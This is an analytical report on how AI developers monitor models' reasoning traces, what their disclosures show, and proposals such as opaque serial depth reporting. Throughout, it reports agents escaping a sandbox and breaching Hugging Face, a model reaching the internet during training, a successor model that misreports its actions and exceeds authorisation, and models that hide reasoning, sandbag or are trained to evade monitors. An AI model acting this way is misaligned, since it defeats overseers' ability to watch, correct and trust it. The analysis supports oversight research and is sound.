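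According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the framework grades risk on five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on a system's intelligence, its uses and the scale at which it operates. These grades could eventually lead to stricter duties for highly capable internal agents, but a developer could grade a model from pre-release tests without monitoring it afterwards. TC260 has since produced version 3.0, which Concordia AI covered in September 2026.

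Other recent measures have similar limits. According to the Future of Life Institute, a draft standard from Shanghai lists deceptive behaviour and self-replication among the capabilities developers should worry about, but the evaluation it requires focuses on cyberattacks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that a new provision on AI in the revised Cybersecurity Law created no new binding obligations for developers.

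The public may also hear less about incidents. Z.ai told the institute that its policy is to notify a regulator promptly if tests show that a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk, but it did not choose the option that adds a public statement. The institute also found that China has no regulatory framework to protect whistleblowers, although Concordia AI reports that legal scholars and other experts have added such protections to an unofficial draft AI law. In the OpenAI case, the victim disclosed the break-in before OpenAI had linked it to its own agents. If a Chinese company's agents damaged only the company's own systems, a report to the authorities might be the only record, and outsiders might never learn whether a monitor had been running.

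Rules on content could make traces less useful for monitoring. If a chat service shows users its model's full reasoning, the company has to consider whether the reasoning, as well as the answer, complies with the rules. It could filter what users see and keep the original for its own monitor. But if it trained the model to write only acceptable reasoning, the model might learn to leave out the reasoning that a monitor needs. There is no evidence that any of these seven companies has trained a model this way, but outsiders would need to know about the training to rule it out.

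### Open weights and who can read the traces

The Future of Life Institute says that the open-weight releases from Z.ai and Alibaba give outside researchers "de facto deep access". Anyone who runs such a model can see everything it generates, including the full reasoning trace. They can run their own monitor on the trace, change or remove parts of it to see whether the answer changes, and examine the model's internal activity. They can do this without the developer's permission and for as long as they like. By comparison, Apollo Research could read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning for two days, and ordinary users of OpenAI's reasoning models see only summaries.

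This lets outsiders measure monitorability without the developer's cooperation, as OpenAI did with models from Moonshot and DeepSeek. A university could run OpenAI's public tests on newer Chinese models and publish results that others could repeat. The evidence about how readable and informative a Chinese model's traces are could therefore become stronger than the evidence for a closed American model, even if the Chinese developer published nothing about them.

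According to the institute, DeepSeek has released intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. If they cover the relevant stages, researchers could also use them to test whether the model became harder to monitor as training progressed. OpenAI did this kind of analysis on its own models after its graders accidentally saw the models' reasoning traces, but outsiders could not repeat it. The checkpoints would not directly show what DeepSeek rewarded, so researchers might find that the model became harder to monitor without being able to explain why.

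Publishing the weights also limits what the developer can monitor. Suppose Z.ai's engineers use the coding agent, a customer uses it through Z.ai's servers, and a bank downloads the weights and runs it on its own machines. In all three cases, the agent writes "Let's hack" in its trace. Z.ai could catch the first two traces if it monitored reasoning in both places, but it would not see the bank's trace unless the bank shared it. The bank could run its own monitor, but a criminal who downloaded the same model would have no reason to, and could retrain it to write less revealing traces.

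A developer that releases its model's weights can't monitor the copies other people run, so the absence of such monitoring is not evidence of neglect. The developer can still monitor its training runs, its own staff's agents and the customers who use its servers. A staged release, such as the one Concordia AI reported for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, could also let a company watch how people use a model before it releases the weights, if the hosted version comes first.

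Reading traces from a downloaded model cannot replace access to the developer's own records. A researcher sees how the released version responds to tasks the researcher chose, but the developer's internal agents may run on an unreleased version, with different tools and access to company systems. METR could establish what OpenAI's agents intended at Hugging Face because OpenAI had kept the traces and let METR read them. If a similar incident happened at Z.ai or DeepSeek, outsiders could use the published weights to study the model's general tendencies, but they would need the company's logs to see what its agents had written at the time.

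## How far disclosure shows dependence on trace monitoring

Outsiders rarely see a developer's logs, so they usually have to infer from what it publishes whether it depends on trace monitoring. A developer's statement shows dependence only if it reflects a monitor that really runs, the monitor covers the activity that matters, and the developer's safety conclusion rests on what the monitor finds in the traces. Doubts about these conditions compound. With invented figures, a reader might be 90% sure that a monitor runs, think it 50% likely that a running monitor covers a given activity, and think it 40% likely that the developer depends on a monitor that covers the activity. Dependence would then be only 18% likely (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4).

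### What a statement or a silence is worth

A company may describe research or plans in words that suggest it already has a monitor running, or it may run a monitor without disclosing it. How much a reader should infer from a company's silence depends on how common each practice is.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 developers monitor traces and 100 don't. If 60% of the developers that monitor say so, and 5% of those that don't monitor appear to say so, then 40 monitoring developers and 95 others are silent. Silence lowers the probability that a developer monitors from 50% to 40 in 135, or about 30%. If only 10% of those that monitor say so, 90 of the 185 silent developers monitor, and the probability is still about 49%.

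| Monitoring developers that say so | Probability after silence | Probability after an apparent claim |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 92% |
| 10% | 49% | 67% |

When very few developers disclose that they depend on trace monitoring, a statement that appears to disclose it is also weaker evidence of dependence, because a larger share of such statements are misleading.

Nobody knows how common trace monitoring is. Anthropic's survey answer didn't mention a trace-reading monitor that the company described a few months later, so a developer's silence may be weak evidence that it doesn't monitor traces, even if it publishes a great deal. Low grades from the Future of Life Institute, such as those for Mistral and DeepSeek, could reflect poor transparency, poor practice or both, as the institute acknowledges of its grades in general.

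Several ratings don't help if they all draw on the same documents. In the second row of the table, a statement favours the existence of a monitor by two to one. If the same statement appears in a blog post, a survey answer and an index, the probability of a monitor stays at 67%, because if the company's account is wrong, all three are wrong. A reader who treated them as independent would multiply 2 × 2 × 2 and wrongly arrive at 89%. The institute's seven reviewers can't correct an error in the company's account either, because they all graded from the same evidence.

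A dated account of monitoring in use is better evidence than a general statement that monitoring is important, even when the company is the source, because staff or investigators could contradict its details much more easily. For example, Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a September incident in which a model in training exploited a network fault to reach the internet. OpenAI says its monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

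### Why developers say too little or too much

Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. A detailed description of a monitor could help an attacker, or the model itself, get around it. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Julian Schulz expects widely deployed models to come across text that explains how to encode their reasoning, including research papers. Developers also have reason to withhold raw traces and architectural details that rivals could copy, but a rival would learn very little from being told that a monitor reads 70% of internal agent sessions.

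Developers may omit coverage figures simply because there is no norm of reporting them. Davies and Bearman suggest that developers could also disclose their internal policies on monitorability, but do not include this among their five indicators.

Other pressures lead companies to overstate their monitoring, for example after an incident. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

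Legal requirements can make a company publish text it might otherwise have kept private, as they did with OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. But if regulators can hold a company to its framework, the company has a reason to use vague phrases like "such as" and "may include". Together, these pressures encourage companies to make broad claims about monitoring and give few details of what it covers.

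### From a running monitor to its coverage

OpenAI's descriptions of its monitoring are hard to reconcile. In August, OpenAI wrote that its efforts had focused especially on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, published the same month, it wrote that training runs were outside the focus of its trace monitoring. Both could be accurate if the training runs were monitored in some other way, but anyone who read only the first description would probably have assumed that a monitor was reading their traces.

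The scope of the expanded system is clearer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. Because the threshold is based on capability rather than release plans, the system would probably have covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

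By 18 November, OpenAI had broadened its claim further, saying in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its monitoring of frontier models now covers "most internal and external deployment settings" and every internal deployment in which a model has tools. This includes at least some customer use, which its survey answer had left out. However, "most" settings could account for a small or a large share of the activity. OpenAI says the expanded monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, but it has not said what share of its total compute that is, as The Next Web points out in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

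Full coverage might not mean that every trace is read. In the expanded system, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at each token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and available reasoning. If the investigators receive only what the classifiers pass on, most traces go unread, and the investigators never examine problems the classifiers miss.

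### A test of dependence

A developer depends on trace monitoring if its safety conclusion would change were the traces to become unreadable and nothing else changed. Heavy spending on a monitor doesn't establish dependence in this sense, and a company can depend on a monitor it barely mentions.

Two hypothetical developers will each use a model only if their safeguards stop at least 95% of sabotage attempts. They run identical trace monitors on whatever gets past their other safeguards. Each monitor catches 90% of the sabotage attempts that reach it with clear traces, 80% with poorer traces and 50% from actions alone.

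| | Stopped by other safeguards | Total with clear traces | Total with poorer traces | Total without traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 80 | 98 | 96 | 90 |
| Developer B | 92 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 96 |

Unlike Developer B, Developer A depends on the traces, because without them it would fall below its own limit. Yet both would go ahead with a model whose traces had become less informative, and both could truthfully publish the same description of the same monitor.

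A developer could also depend on a monitor that isn't running where the developer thinks it is. Its safety conclusion would then depend on a check that wasn't happening, which is more dangerous than knowingly having no monitor.

OpenAI could run the technical part of the test itself. Business Today reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A second replay with the reasoning removed would show how much the traces contributed.

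The rest of the test concerns decisions, and outsiders could apply it only if a company announced in advance how far it would let monitorability fall before stopping. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar recommendation, that developers use monitorability scores to guide their choices of algorithms, data and architectures. They might then reject a slight gain in capability if it made traces much less legible.

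### Reading the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra even though its monitorability had fallen substantially. The release is the closest thing on record to a public test of dependence on trace monitoring, but only a partial one, because Astra's less informative traces still had some use. Three explanations are consistent with OpenAI's decision to release it.

OpenAI may never have depended much on traces. Its Preparedness Framework allows it to argue that a model is safe without them, and says its layers of protection "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". A later decision supports this reading. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts that OpenAI withheld the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had gone ahead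 with a release despite bad results on monitorability. But the declines in behaviour and monitorability may have differed in severity, and if the testers used traces to recognise the deception, the decision to withhold the model relied on traces too.

A less charitable explanation is that OpenAI did depend on traces and accepted a weaker safeguard in exchange for a more capable model. OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core goal, yet it released a model that can do far more without writing anything down. Davies and Bearman see competitive incentives to remove the need for written reasoning, which could make models considerably cheaper and more capable. But there is no public evidence that OpenAI had a comparably capable, more monitorable model and turned it down. OpenAI also accepted significant costs and delays to its research that summer to tighten security, which counts somewhat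 against the idea that it always put capability first.

Other safeguards may also have made up for the loss. By the time it released Astra, OpenAI had added classifiers that read a model's internal activity and so don't depend on it writing honestly. It had also isolated untrusted code more strongly and tightened network restrictions. However, The Next Web describes expanded trace monitoring as the core of the new system, so OpenAI seems to have supplemented trace monitoring more than replaced it. Some losses are also hard for other safeguards to make up. For example, a sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but it can't reveal that the agent is failing a test on purpose.

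The evidence best fits the view that dependence varies by stage of a model's development and release. OpenAI wrote in November that during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, "we depend more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring", while alignment and system-level controls matter more as the model gains broader access. If OpenAI already worked this way in September, the release to customers was the decision least likely to reveal dependence on traces.

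OpenAI's decisions about training and internal use are stronger evidence of dependence on monitoring. In August it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks while it secured its research environments and expanded monitoring. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), published in July, describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model that had failed in ways its tests had not captured. OpenAI restored limited access after adding several safeguards, including monitoring of the model's whole sequence of activity. These decisions suggest that OpenAI depends on monitoring, but they don't show that it depends on readable traces, since a monitor can also follow a sequence of actions.

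### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case, a method that AI developers have borrowed from safety-critical industries, could do much to show how far a developer depends on trace monitoring. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that it has to be defensible for a particular use of the system. On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, they call for live monitoring that catches a high share of misaligned actions, alerts a person on call and automatically pauses the run before it does harm. OpenAI also recommends storing transcripts where agents can't alter them.

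If OpenAI had to make such a safety case before a training run could proceed, a fall in monitorability could stop the run. The public learned of the fall in Astra's monitorability from a system card, when the model was ready for release. But the September guidelines cover neither internal nor external deployment, and OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage. thezvi thought full implementation of the September plan would be a huge improvement, though perhaps not enough.

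In Schulz's roadmap, a developer making a safety case based on traces must show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning, and that a monitor would catch any written reasoning that would enable one. The trace can contain irrelevant or invented reasons, as long as the model can't work out how to do serious harm without the monitor noticing.

To show the first part, testers have to repeat tests of dangerous capabilities with the trace switched off. They can overestimate what the model can do without a trace if it can still reason somewhere else, such as in its answer to the user. They can underestimate its ability if it fails on purpose or has no room for filler text, since models can do extra computation while writing meaningless words. Astra's greater ability to work without a trace has made the first part harder to show.

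For the second part, testers help the model evade the monitor. They explain how the monitor works, suggest ways to hide reasoning, give the model private space to plan and automate the search for better methods. Finally, they train the model against the monitor. Enough such training lets models escape detection completely, so the developer must also argue that ordinary training never applied comparable pressure. Schulz considers rigorously comparing the two kinds of training an open problem. A developer whose graders had accidentally seen traces would have to account for that exposure in this argument.

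Any route to catastrophe that involves no readable reasoning needs a separate argument. A reader of the finished case could then test its dependence on traces by crossing out every claim that relies on them and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

### Proposals for better disclosure

Researchers have mostly proposed disclosures about whether models still need to reason in writing. One measure of this need is opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable step such as a written word. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts only operations that must happen one after another. For example, adding four numbers takes two steps, because a circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums.

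For Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model from Google, they calculate that the depth is at most

4370 + 8 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight steps, and at the model's maximum length the bound is 4,490. The bound for the largest version, with 27 billion parameters, is 11,662.

Depth can vary greatly with architecture. In an ordinary Transformer with L layers, D numbers in each internal state and T tokens, it grows roughly in line with L × (log T + log D). In a recurrent network, which passes hidden information directly from one token to the next, it grows with (L + T) × log D. With 50 layers, 4,096 numbers per state and 8,192 tokens, the first formula gives 1,250 and the second 98,904, nearly 80 times as much, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors. A model that reasons in internal states instead of words could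 have even greater depth.

The result depends on which steps count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the user. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a fixed standard in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Their version can be calculated before training from the architecture, training recipe and planned deployment. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't affect the figure, which keeps it stable but also means it wouldn't change if a model learned to leave incriminating reasoning out of its trace. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want developers to report it alongside direct tests of monitorability.

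A week after Astra's release, Ryan Greenblatt and two colleagues set out a broader plan in Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). They ask companies to report the approximate range of opaque serial depth across all general-purpose models, including internal prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. An outside evaluator would verify the figures, interviewing employees if necessary. Employees could also report false claims to the evaluator. This verification is weaker than inspecting the architecture, but companies worried about leaks may be more willing to accept it.

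Greenblatt and his colleagues also want companies to share their evidence on monitorability regularly, for example every six months, and to let outside experts see the unredacted results and run their own experiments. Finally, they want each company to publish a policy on architectures that allow more hidden reasoning, explaining what evidence the company needs before it accepts that such an architecture is still monitorable and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

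Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan go further in an essay published by the DeepMind Institute on 16 September. As Davies and Bearman summarise it, they want developers to preserve transparent architectures, through their own commitments or possibly regulation. They also want closer scrutiny of training that might make traces opaque. A developer that moved away from written reasoning would have to show that monitorability had not suffered, whereas Greenblatt's plan would let it accept a loss if it explained its reasons.

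Davies and Bearman's indicators mostly measure results, such as how many harmful actions a monitor catches, and would fit into existing system cards. They warn that developers might optimise for any figure they have to report, which is partly why they ask for several indicators and don't prescribe the tests. The forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* is about reasoning in internal states that people can't read, which is called neuralese. One contributor argues that monitorability tests alone would make models look safer than they are, and suggests commitments on both test results and architecture.

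Greenblatt's plan, like Davies and Bearman's indicators, leaves out coverage. But the policy Redwood Research asks for would show something about dependence on trace monitoring, because a company would have to state its terms before it knew how the next model had turned out. If OpenAI had published such a policy before September, readers could have checked whether Astra met it.
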